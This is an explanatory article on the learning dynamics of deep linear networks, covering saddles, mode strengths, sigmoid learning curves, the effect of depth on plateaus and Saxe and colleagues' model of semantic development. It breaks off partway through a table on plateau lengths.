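# The neural race analysis of deep linear networks: how depth and pathways set the order of learning

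## Linear networks, gradient descent and the question of learning order

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear steps. It consists of two or more weight matrices, grids of adjustable numbers, applied to an input one after the other. Such a network is too weak for most practical work. Researchers study it because they can often solve its training equations exactly, and because the solutions reproduce some of the odd behaviour of networks whose equations nobody can solve. In 2022 Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen extended the approach to networks with several routes from input to output, where gates switch routes on and off from one example to the next. They described training in these networks as a neural race, in which all the routes grow at the same time and the fastest tends to end up performing the task. Both lines of work address which part of a task a network learns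 first, and what determines the order.

### Plateaus, drops and a regular order

During training, a network's error often barely changes for a long stretch and then drops within a few steps. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, set out to explain this pattern, which was familiar from many earlier simulations. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, give a very small modern example. They trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the architecture behind current language models, to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number. The model quickly learned to make that copy, and then its error hardly moved.

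During the plateau, though, the model's attention map (the table that sets how much each output draws on each position in the input) was already shifting toward the right positions. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at those positions by ten from the start of training, the model converged sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer. So attention to the right positions was growing slowly during the plateau, but this growth did not yet show up in the error.

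Larger networks show steps too. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites stepwise curves in residual networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers as experimenters vary the size of the starting weights or a related scale. In language models, the overall error falls smoothly for most of training, but Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that the smoothness comes from combining the errors on all examples into one number. When they grouped examples whose error changes in similar ways, they found sudden breakthroughs that did not show in the total.

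Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested saved intermediate versions of language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks, and noted when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic came late. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' learning orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The agreement fell substantially when they instead noted when each model reached some fraction of its own best score. They guess that this is because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own low best score very early, without being able to do the task. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar regularity in more than 1,400 saved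 versions of models from three architectures. Over training, the models' predictions come to match the statistics of longer and longer runs of words.

Language models have nonlinear layers and train on a different measure of error, so none of this is evidence that they obey the equations below. But in a linear network, plateaus, drops and a fixed order of learning all appear together, and a person can work out why by hand.

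### A linear map with nonlinear training

A layer is a row of units, each holding one number. A weight matrix connects each layer to the next. Its entry in row j and column k multiplies the value of unit k in the earlier layer to give that unit's contribution to unit j in the later one. A linear network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, turns the input x into the output W₂W₁x, where W₁ is the first weight matrix and W₂ is the second.

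The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix W, so a network without a hidden layer could compute the same function. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, gave this as one of the usual reasons for finding linear networks uninteresting. They studied these networks anyway, because W does not show how W₁ and W₂ change during training.

Training needs a measure of failure. The squared error takes the difference between the target y and the output, squares its entries, and adds these up over all the examples. Gradient descent changes every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the error most steeply, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. If the steps shrink toward zero, the path of the weights becomes smooth and a differential equation describes it. This limit is gradient flow. For one hidden layer, Saxe and colleagues write it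 as

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx) W₁ᵀ

Here τ is one over the learning rate, and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The input-output correlation matrix Σyx is the sum of yxᵀ over examples, where x is the input and y is the target, and the input correlation matrix Σxx is the sum of xxᵀ. Training depends on the data only through these two matrices, so two datasets with the same matrices train the network identically from the same initial weights.

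In both lines, the bracket is the correlation in the data minus the part that the network already reproduces. Each layer's equation multiplies this bracket by the other layer's weights, so the speed at which W₁ changes depends on W₂ and vice versa, and multiplying out the right-hand sides gives products of three weights. A network with no hidden layer instead follows τ dW/dt = Σyx − WΣxx, which is linear in W. Its solution starts changing immediately from any starting point and slows as it approaches the answer. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep linear network as linear in its inputs and highly nonlinear in its parameters.

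### Splitting a task into modes

The equations are much easier to read when Σxx is the identity matrix. This holds when each example activates a different input unit, or after whitening, a common preprocessing step that removes correlations between inputs. Σyx then contains everything about the task that matters for learning.

Take two examples. The input (1, 0) has the target (3, −1), and the input (0, 1) has the target (1, −3). The input-output correlation matrix has these targets as its columns:

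| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | −1 | −3 |

The matrix maps equal inputs, (1, 1), to (4, −4), which is 4 times (1, −1). It maps opposite inputs, (1, −1), to (2, 2), which is 2 times (1, 1). The two input patterns are at right angles, and so are the two output patterns. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into pairs of patterns like these. Each pair is a mode, and its singular value, or mode strength, s, is the factor between the input and output patterns once both are scaled to length 1. Here the strengths are 4 and 2.

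The strong mode carries what the two examples have in common, a target near (2, −2). The weak mode carries the difference between them, adding (1, 1) for one example and subtracting it for the other. A network that always outputs zero has a squared error of 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20 on this task. Learning the strong mode removes 4² = 16 of that, and learning the weak mode removes the remaining 2² = 4.

### Why the error stands still

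Suppose that one mode has the hidden layer to itself. Let a be the weight that carries the mode from the input into the hidden layer, and b the weight that carries it on to the output. The network then reproduces the mode with strength ab, and apart from a constant factor its error is

(s − ab)²

with τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab). At a = b = 0 both speeds are zero, although the error is s² and nothing has been learned. If a and b move away from zero with the same sign, the product ab is positive and the error falls. If they move away with opposite signs, it rises. A point like this, where the gradient vanishes but some direction still leads down, is a saddle.

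Training that starts near the saddle is slow. Take s = 4 and τ = 1. With a = b = 0.01 each weight grows at a speed of about 0.04, and the error is 15.9992 out of 16. With a = b = 1 the speed is 3, some 75 times higher. On a plot of the error this looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop, though the weights were growing all along, in proportion to their own size. (A start with exactly a = −b is the unlucky case: the weights shrink into the saddle and stay there. Almost any random start avoids this.)

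Without the hidden layer, the error is (s − w)², a parabola with a steep slope at w = 0. The saddle comes from multiplying the layers' weights together. *Models of representation learning dynamics*, a set of lecture slides by Saxe, plots the error for chains of one to five layers with equal weights, and the curve is flat at zero when there are two or more layers.

The same arithmetic suggests that the network learns stronger modes first. While ab is small, a and b grow at a rate proportional to s. If both modes in the example start with weights of 0.01, the weak mode's weights grow about tenfold, to 0.1, in the time the strong mode's weights take to grow a hundredfold, to about 1. The total error falls from 20 toward 4, stays near 4 for a while, and then falls to zero. Saxe and colleagues solved for the full learning curve in networks with one hidden layer.

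### No traps, many saddles

A saddle delays training, but a bad local minimum, where the error is lower than at all nearby points but not the lowest possible, would stop it. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that a linear network with one hidden layer has no bad local minima. On squared error, every minimum is global, and every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle. The proof assumes that no input is a linear combination of the others and that the modes have distinct, nonzero strengths. When the inputs correlate, a slightly more general condition replaces the one on strengths. Baldi and Hornik considered these conditions mild, since a tiny perturbation of the data restores them. The best weights are unique only up to changes that leave the output the same, such as doubling W₁ and halving W₂.

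The theorem also identifies the saddles. When Σxx is the identity, the network at each saddle fits a subset of the modes perfectly and the rest not at all. In the two-example task with two hidden units, the saddles have errors of 20 (no modes fitted), 16 (only the weak mode) and 4 (only the strong mode), and the minimum has zero error. With a single hidden unit, the network can fit only one mode, so fitting the strong mode alone becomes the global minimum, and fitting the weak mode alone remains a saddle.

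Baldi and Hornik asserted that the main features carry over to networks with more hidden layers. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi gave a short argument that collapses the deep network into two matrices at its narrowest layer and applies the earlier result. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, still treated the claim as a conjecture and proved it for any depth and any layer widths. Deeper networks can also have saddles with no direction of negative curvature, which two-layer networks lack. For example, the first and second derivatives of the error (s − abc)² of a three-layer chain all vanish at a = b = c = 0, so the error surface is flatter there than at the two-layer saddle. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in their survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, warn that training can slow down so much near such points that someone stops it too early.

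Baldi also worried that the lower the error at a saddle, the fewer directions lead out of it. Knowing where the saddles are isn't enough to tell how serious this problem is, because training may not pass all of them and the time it spends near each one is unknown. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove that nested saddles of this sort also exist in convolutional and attention networks. Their argument that training moves from one saddle to the next is partly heuristic. They also point out that the same architectures can learn smoothly, without stages, from different starting weights.

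### Rich and lazy training

In the rich regime, training starts from small weights, and the hidden layers change substantially to suit the task. A deep linear network in this regime learns its modes in sequence, strongest first, with plateaus in between.

In the lazy regime, a wide network starts from large weights, and its output changes substantially while its hidden features barely change. The error falls smoothly, and according to Wendin and Altafini's survey, the network learns all the modes at the same time.

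A linear network's output can change substantially while its weights barely move. Suppose two hidden units carry a mode of strength 4, the first with weights 10 in and 10 out, the second with 10 in and −10 out. Their contributions are 100 and −100, so the output is zero. If gradient descent moves each weight by 0.1, the output becomes 10.1 × 10.1 − 9.9 × 9.9 = 4, and the network has learned the mode with a change of only one per cent in each weight. It did not have to escape a nearby saddle. A mode of strength 2 with the same starting weights would close its gap at the same proportional rate, so strength no longer decides the order of learning. In wide networks, random initial weights produce this kind of cancellation without special tuning.

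Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named the regime in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They call training lazy when it stays close throughout to the training of a model whose output depends linearly on its weights. They showed that scaling up the output makes essentially any model lazy if its output starts near zero. The image-recognition networks they tested performed worse when trained this way, and they concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning. This is decent evidence that rich training matters in practice, but it concerns training from scratch. Simon and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that fine-tuning language models is close to lazy. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) solves linear networks across the whole range between the two regimes and finds that the architecture and the relative scale of the weights matter as well as their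 overall size.

### Two kinds of competition

"Competition" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

Modes can interfere with each other. With several hidden units, each mode has a list of weights a into the hidden layer and a list b out of it, and the network reproduces the mode with strength a·b, the sum of the products unit by unit. If the list a of one mode overlaps with the list b of another, the input pattern of the first mode wrongly produces some of the output pattern of the second. Saxe and colleagues show that the total error contains a term (s − a·b)² for every mode, plus the square of every such overlap between different modes. Gradient descent pushes the overlapping lists apart. Once the lists of different modes are at right angles, they stay so, and each mode grows independently of the others. Most exact solutions assume such decoupled weights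 from the start. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that small random weights follow the decoupled solution closely, with some delay.

The other meaning is the neural race. A pathway is a route from an input layer to an output layer through a sequence of weight matrices, and some networks have two pathways that can both carry the same mode. If the first has weights a and b and the second has weights c and d, the error is (s − ab − cd)². The remaining shortfall, s − ab − cd, drives the growth of both pathways. Once the faster one has made up most of the shortfall, little is left to drive the slower one, which stops growing at whatever strength it has reached. Decoupling the modes does not prevent this, because both pathways are learning the same mode.

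## One hidden layer learning a hierarchy of items

Once the modes of a task stop interfering, a network with one hidden layer learns each mode along a curve with a simple formula, which Saxe and colleagues derived in 2013. The algebra is short, and a task with four items is enough to work through every step numerically.

### Four items, seven properties

The task comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, a paper about how people come to know which things have which properties. The network receives one of four items and has to output its properties. Each item switches on its own input unit and no other, which is known as a one-hot input. Σxx is then the identity matrix, and the input-output correlation matrix is just the table of facts:

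| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The 2019 simulation multiplies the whole table by a constant, which leaves the order of learning unchanged.)

The input patterns of the modes follow the groups in the table. One pattern has the same value for all four items, (1, 1, 1, 1). Another separates the animals from the plants, (1, 1, −1, −1). Of the last two, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from the rose.

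Each mode's strength is the square root of a sum of property counts. Every item has three properties, shares two with its partner, and shares one with each item of the other pair. For the first pattern, the counts sum to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so the strength is about 2.65. For animals against plants, the other pair's counts are subtracted, so the sum is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 and the strength is about 1.73. The two patterns within pairs each give 3 − 2 = 1, so their strengths are also 1. A network that outputs only zeros has a squared error of 12, one for each 1 in the table, and the modes account for 7, 3, 1 and 1 of it.

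### Rewriting the weights in terms of modes

The original weights run from single items to hidden units and from hidden units to single properties. The trick is to describe the same weights as running from input patterns to hidden units and on to output patterns. Write the singular value decomposition as Σyx = USVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input patterns, the columns of U are the output patterns, and S has the mode strengths on its diagonal. Now set W₁ = AVᵀ and W₂ = UB, and put these into the two gradient flow equations. Because UᵀU and VᵀV are both the identity, U and V cancel:

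τ dA/dt = Bᵀ(S − BA)

τ dB/dt = (S − BA)Aᵀ

The substitution only rotates the coordinates, so gradient descent takes the same path as before, but the task now appears in the equations as a diagonal matrix.

Column i of A is the list aᵢ of weights from input pattern i to the hidden units, and row i of B is the list bᵢ of weights from the hidden units to output pattern i. Their equations are

τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ

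τ dbᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) aᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (bᵢ·aⱼ) aⱼ

The first term on each line is cooperative. While the network has not fully learned mode i, this term adds some of bᵢ to aᵢ and some of aᵢ to bᵢ, so the two lists grow and align. The sum is competitive and contains the interference between modes described earlier. If the hidden units that respond to "animal, not plant" also contribute slightly to "flies, doesn't swim", the network partly predicts that every animal flies, including the salmon. The competitive terms make the full equations hard to solve.

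### A mode on its own

Saxe and colleagues got around the difficulty by starting from decoupled weights, with both lists of a mode pointing the same way. The easiest case is one hidden unit per mode. The competitive terms are then zero and stay zero, which leaves each mode with the two-weight chain from the discussion of saddles:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

In his lecture slides Saxe tells students that full networks "act like several 1D chains".

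Setting up decoupled weights exactly requires decomposing Σyx first, which already gives the answer to the task. The solution is therefore useful only if ordinary small random weights behave in much the same way. Simulations further down suggest that they do on tasks like this one, and a later section examines the question in more detail.

To get a simple formula, we need to reduce the two weights to one variable. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes both right-hand sides equal to ab(s − ab). So a² and b² change at the same rate, and a² − b² stays constant during training. Plotted against each other, the weights move along a hyperbola. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in which multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by the same factor, such as doubling a and halving b, leaves the output unchanged. By Noether's theorem, best known from physics, a continuous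 symmetry of this kind comes with a conserved quantity.

The conserved quantity, a² − b², explains why small starting weights end up balanced. Suppose the strongest mode starts at a = 0.03 and b = 0.01, a threefold imbalance. This difference is 0.0008 and stays constant during training. By the time ab reaches 2.65, both weights are near 1.63 and differ by about 0.0002. If the weights instead start at a = 3 and b = 0, they finish near 3.12 and 0.85, so nearly all the change is in the layer that started out weak.

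In *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, a summary of his thesis, Saxe applied this second case to perceptual learning. When people practise judging the orientation of lines, experiments have generally found larger changes in higher visual areas than in the primary visual cortex, which already has the sharpest tuning for orientation. In his model, the first layer is tuned to orientation and the second starts at zero, and gradient descent changes the second layer earlier and more. Saxe argues that, for the same reason, the brain's changes should fall on the least informative layers, though the model matches only the broad pattern of the findings.

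For small starting weights it is reasonable to set a = b and follow only their product, u = ab, the strength with which the network currently reproduces the mode. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). When a = b, both squares equal u, so

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, familiar from populations that grow until they run short of food. While u is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. Growth is fastest when u reaches s/2, and after that the remaining gap shrinks at the same rate, 2s/τ. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time to go from a starting strength u₀ to any later strength u:

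t = (τ/2s) ln [ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

Solving for u gives the whole learning curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The curve is a sigmoid, an S shape that lies flat near zero, climbs, and flattens out at s. It passes the halfway point at

t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is of the order τ/s. Doubling the strength of a mode nearly halves its learning time. Saxe and colleagues also solved the case where a and b differ, and found the same dependence on s when the difference is small.

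### From "everything grows" to "salmon don't fly"

Take u₀ = 0.001 for every mode and τ = 1. Time is then the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001 one unit is a thousand steps. The formula gives these halfway times:

| Mode | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
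| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 |

Adding up the modes shows what the network outputs along the way. Below are its outputs for the salmon if each mode finished before the next one began:

| Salmon | After the shared mode | After animals against plants | After canary against salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Has roots | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
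| Swims | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Has bark | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the network outputs the average of all four items for every item. In the second, it outputs the average of the two animals for each animal. It distinguishes the salmon from the canary only in the last step. The total error falls from 12 to 5, then to 2, then to 0.

With u₀ = 0.001 the steps overlap. A mode takes about 2.2τ/s to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its strength. This is 0.83 for the shared mode and 1.27 for animals against plants, but their halfway times are only 0.66 apart. Smaller starting weights separate the steps. At u₀ = 0.000001 the halfway times are 2.79, 4.15 and 6.91, while each climb takes as long as before. As u₀ goes to zero, the fraction of the total training time taken by each climb also goes to zero, and the error curve becomes a staircase.

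If the network has fewer hidden units than there are modes, learning stops early, at the global minimum that Baldi and Hornik identified. With two hidden units, this network would learn what all items share and how animals differ from plants, but it would still predict a 50% chance that a salmon can fly.

The hidden layer shows the same progression: the animals move away from the plants as a group, and separate from each other later. Along each mode's direction, an item's coordinate is √u times its entry in the mode's input pattern. All four items start at almost the same point. At time 2.6, the canary is 1.26 from the oak and only 0.55 from the salmon. By the end of training, those distances are 1.65 and 1.41.

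These distances don't depend on which hidden unit does what, because rotating the hidden layer changes every unit's activity but leaves the distances the same. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in a preprint of the semantic development paper, trained two networks from different small random weights. Their individual hidden units responded quite differently, but the similarities between items were nearly identical. Two networks that started from large random weights learned the same outputs but had different similarities between items.

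### Thirty-two items and a tanh network

To test the formula on a larger dataset, Saxe and colleagues generated 32 items with 1,000 features each from a binary tree with five levels of branching. For each feature, a coin flip sets the value at the root to +1 or −1. The value then passes down the tree to the items, with a 0.1 chance of changing sign on each branch. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore share the same value for most features, and the number of shared values falls as the items become more distantly related.

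The tree determines the modes. One mode covers what all items share, one covers the first split, two cover the next pair of splits, and so on down to sixteen modes that each separate two neighbouring items. For 1,000 features, the average strengths calculated from the probabilities are about 81, 56, 47, 38, 29 and 19 from the top of the tree to the bottom. With the simulation's learning rate of 0.0005 and starting strength of one millionth, the formula gives a halfway time of around 225 steps for the strongest mode and around 880 for the weakest.

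The linear network started from small random weights, so its modes competed, but its learning curves still had the predicted shape and order. The curves ran later than predicted, and Saxe and colleagues measured this delay at the halfway point over 100 random starts. The delay arises partly because a mode's lists a and b point in unrelated directions at a random start. In the equations, only their sum grows early in training, while their difference dies away. The modes also take some time to stop interfering with each other.

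Saxe and colleagues then trained a nonlinear network on the same items. Its hidden units applied tanh, a function that squashes any number to between −1 and 1. Such a network has no exact modes of its own, so they computed the correlation between its inputs and outputs during training and measured how much of each of the data's modes that correlation contained. The resulting curves also followed the formula reasonably well, with some delay.

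The simulation is good evidence that the formula still works with random starting weights on tree-structured data, but weak evidence about nonlinear networks in general. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a tanh network with small weights starts out almost linear and should match the formula early in training. Saxe and colleagues write that the solutions should not stay accurate once a network enters its nonlinear range, and that the similarity they found on this task is likely to depend on the problem. A linear network can also learn the whole task, so the task did not require the nonlinearity of the tanh units.

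### The same facts without a hidden layer

A single weight matrix can store the table of canaries and roses just as well. For each mode its equation is τ dw/dt = s − w, where w is the strength the network has reached, and from a start at zero the solution is

w(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here s sets only the height of the curve, so every mode reaches half its final strength at the same time, 0.69. Throughout learning, every output in the table equals its correct value times the same growing fraction.

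A hidden layer slows learning at the start, when the network has to escape the saddle, but it can speed learning up near the end. Saxe and colleagues compare how long networks with and without a hidden layer need to get from a small strength ε to within ε of the final strength s. Without a hidden layer it takes about τ ln(s/ε), and with one it takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). For the shared mode and ε = 0.001, at the same learning rate, the times are 7.9 without a hidden layer and 3.0 with one. For the modes of strength 1, both networks need 6.9.

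The contrast is clearest in the output for whether a salmon can fly, where the correct value is 0. With no hidden layer and a start at zero, the output stays at 0 throughout training. With a hidden layer and u₀ = 0.001, it climbs to about 0.38 near time 2.6 and falls back to 0.02 by time 5. The first two modes push it up, since animals on average fly more than living things do, and only the third brings it down. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation. It can arise for any item and property on which different modes push the output in opposite directions. The total error falls the whole time, because improvements in the other outputs outweigh the temporary error about salmon. Saxe and colleagues also prove that illusory correlations never occur in the network without a hidden layer, because each of its outputs moves steadily in one direction.

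### Broad categories first, in networks and in children

Psychologists have long reported that infants and children tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and that a child's knowledge can reorganise suddenly after a period of little visible change. An earlier simulation by Rogers and McClelland showed a similar pattern in a nonlinear network. The hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. This is called progressive differentiation, and nobody could say exactly which part of the network or the data caused it.

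In 2019, Saxe and colleagues gave an answer for the linear case. They calculated the modes of data from a branching tree like the one above and showed that broader splits always have larger strengths. With those strengths, the sigmoid formula predicts that the hidden layer separates the items from the top of the tree downwards. The waves of differentiation require both a hidden layer and modes of different strengths. Without a hidden layer, tree-structured data produces none, and if the modes were equally strong, the hidden layer would learn them all together.

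Children make errors that resemble these illusory correlations. Some believe that worms have bones, although no one has taught them this and they could not have seen it in a worm. Psychologists have used such errors to argue against the idea that children simply accumulate associations one at a time. The network's brief, partial prediction that a salmon can fly is a small counterexample to that argument, since it comes from plain error correction on accurate data.

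A third parallel is in how children and the network generalize a new fact. A young child who is told that a canary has some new property may extend it to distant relatives, while an older child extends it only to close ones. In the 2018 preprint, the network learns the new fact by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit. The property then spreads to other items according to how similar they are to the canary in the hidden layer. On the four-item task at time 1.49, a new property of the canary carries over to the salmon at 0.95 of full strength and to the oak at 0.77. At time 2.6 the figures are 0.86 and 0.28, and when training is complete they are 0.37 and 0.14.

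On data from a branching tree, the theory always predicts that the top level is learned first. This doesn't fit easily with the well-known finding that people name things fastest at a middle level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". How often people use the words probably explains some of the middle level's advantage, and naming studies usually involve older participants. But the middle level still often came first in experiments that controlled how often each category appeared.

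Saxe and colleagues respond by changing the data. If members of different categories are actively unlike each other, so that their similarity is negative, the distinction between those categories becomes stronger and broader ones become weaker. In the four-item task, changing the similarity between the pairs from 1 to −1 would swap the first two strengths, and the network would learn the distinction between animals and plants before anything the four items have in common. This preserves the theory, but it means that "broad before fine" holds only for certain data. Predicting the order for a child would require measuring the similarities in that child's world. The 2019 paper compares the shapes of learning curves with the developmental literature but doesn't fit them to the records of particular children.

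The same paper also asks when a category is too faint to learn at all. Imagine a large table of random facts in which a certain group of items tends to share a certain group of features. Noise has modes of its own, and a category has to stand out from them. Let p be the chance that a member has one of the category's features, and q the chance of a 1 anywhere else in the table. In the limit of a very large table, the network recovers some of the category only if

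[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1

where the category has Kₒ items and K_f features, and the table has Nₒ and N_f. If the fraction in square brackets is 1, then 40 items sharing 40 features are enough in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with a score of about 1.26.

### When the inputs resemble each other

One-hot inputs make a canary look no more like a salmon than like an oak. Real inputs overlap, and then Σxx is no longer the identity. The exact solution survives in one special case, where the inputs vary along the same patterns that the task uses. Each mode then has an input variance λ as well as a strength s. Following the steps above with the matrix equation in the 2013 paper by Saxe and colleagues gives

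τ du/dt = 2u(s − λu)

The mode still follows a sigmoid and grows at a rate set by s, but it now levels off at s/λ because a stronger input pattern needs less amplification.

Resemblance matters mainly because it changes s. Suppose each animal also switches on the other animal's input unit at half strength, and the plants do likewise. The properties stay the same. The patterns "all items" and "animals against plants" become 1.5 times as large in the input, and the differences within pairs become half as large. The mode strengths change by the same factors:

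| Mode | Strength, one-hot | Half learned at | Strength, overlapping | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 2.65 | 1.49 | 3.97 | 0.94 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | 2.60 | 1.36 |
| Each difference within a pair | 1 | 3.45 | 0.5 | 7.60 |

The network now learns sooner what items that look alike have in common, and much later what distinguishes them. If the canary had looked like the oak, the overlap would have slowed learning of the distinction between animals and plants. In general, input correlations speed up learning of a distinction when the inputs vary a lot along it, and slow learning when they vary little.

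The *Supplementary Information* by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli illustrates this with rectangles. The network receives the lengths of two sides and must output their difference, scaled to a fixed size. When the two lengths are strongly correlated, most rectangles are nearly square, so the difference is a weak signal and learning is slow. The supplement is right that correlation slows learning, but it overstates the effect because its equation for a single mode has an extra factor of λ that doesn't follow from the matrix equation printed just before it. With side lengths of variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 and u₀ = 0.001, learning takes roughly four times as long as with uncorrelated sides under the corrected equation, and nearly forty times as long under the supplement's.

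If the inputs vary along different patterns from those the task uses, the modes no longer separate and the formula doesn't apply, even if the modes start out decoupled. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues checked one real dataset, the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and found that the input correlations were approximately aligned with the task of naming the digit.

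## The same task with more layers in the chain

Adding layers changes the timing of learning and makes the size of the starting weights matter much more. It doesn't let the network compute anything new about canaries and roses, because the product of the weight matrices is still a single matrix. The table of facts, its modes and their strengths also stay the same.

### From two weights to D

Let D be the number of weight matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has D = 2. For the weights to be decoupled, the output patterns of each matrix must be the input patterns of the next. The input patterns of the first matrix and the output patterns of the last must also match those of the task. Wendin and Altafini show that gradient flow preserves this alignment. If the layers are aligned with each other but not with the data, they generally lose their alignment during training.

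Each mode then has one weight per layer, a₁ to a_D, and the network reproduces the mode with strength u = a₁a₂…a_D. Gradient flow on the error (s − u)² gives, for layer i,

τ daᵢ/dt = (product of the other D − 1 weights) × (s − u)

Multiplying both sides by aᵢ makes the right-hand side u(s − u), which is the same for every layer. All the squares aᵢ² therefore change at the same rate. As with two weights, the difference between any two squares stays constant, so layers that start equal stay equal.

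If every weight equals a, then u = a^D and τ da/dt = a^(D−1)(s − u). The chain rule gives du/dt = D a^(D−1) da/dt, so

τ du/dt = D u^(2−2/D) (s − u)

Saxe and colleagues derived this equation in 2013. At D = 1 the power of u disappears, leaving the equation for a network without a hidden layer. At D = 2 it is the logistic equation of the two-layer solution. As D grows beyond 2, the exponent rises from 1 towards 2, so a small u grows more and more slowly at first.

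### Longer plateaus and wider gaps

During the plateau u is negligible next to s, so τ da/dt is roughly s a^(D−1). With τ = 1 and a starting weight a₀ in every layer, the plateau lasts about

ln(1/a₀) / s for D = 2

1 / ((D − 2) s a₀^(D−2)) for D = 3 or more

With two matrices, a weight grows at a rate proportional to its size. With three, the rate is proportional to the square of the weight, so growing from 0.1 to 0.2 takes half of the plateau. With four, the same doubling takes three quarters of the plateau, and when it ends the network reproduces a mode of strength 1 at a strength of only 0.0016.

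These are the halfway times for the four-item task when every weight starts at 0.1, from the full equation:

| Mode | Strength | Two matrices | Three matrices | Four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 2.65 | 1.05 | 3.55 | 18.8 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 1.49 | 5.36 | 28.7 |
| Each difference within a pair | 1 | 2.30 | 9.14 | 49.7 |

(The two-matrix times are shorter than in the earlier table for this task because the starting strength is now 0.1² = 0.01 instead of 0.001.)

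The order is the same at every depth, but the time between the first mode and the last grows from 1.2 with two matrices to 5.6 with three and 31 with four. The climbs get slightly shorter, with a mode of strength 1 taking 2.2 to go from 10 to 90 per cent with two matrices, 2.0 with three and 1.8 with four. The steps overlap heavily with two matrices, but with four the network gives both animals the same answers for long periods and then separates the salmon from the canary quite abruptly.

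Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, proved a general version of this for a simplified chain in which all the layers share one weight. They call two modes incrementally learned if the stronger one is nearly finished before the weaker one has changed much, which happens only if the starting strength is small enough. Let r be the stronger mode's strength divided by the weaker's. As r approaches 1, the largest starting strength that works shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) at D = 2, but only as a power of r − 1 at D = 3 and beyond. For the strongest mode of the four-item task to reach 90 per cent before the second strongest passes 10 per cent, the starting weights must be below about 0.005 with two matrices, but only below about 0.2 with three. Clean stages are therefore much easier to get in deeper networks, at starting sizes that someone might plausibly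 use.

The long plateaus also occur without decoupled weights. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) studied networks with a single output and small random weights. They proved that the time to escape the saddle at zero grows as ln(1/a₀) for two matrices and as 1/a₀^(D−2) for three or more, where a₀ is now the overall scale of the random weights.

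### When a weak mode overtakes a strong one

So far every mode has started with weights of the same size. Suppose instead that one mode is half as strong as another but starts with weights twice as large. In the plateau formula for three or more matrices, halving s doubles the length of the plateau, and doubling a₀ divides it by 2^(D−2).

| Plateau length | Two matrices | Three matrices | Four matrices |
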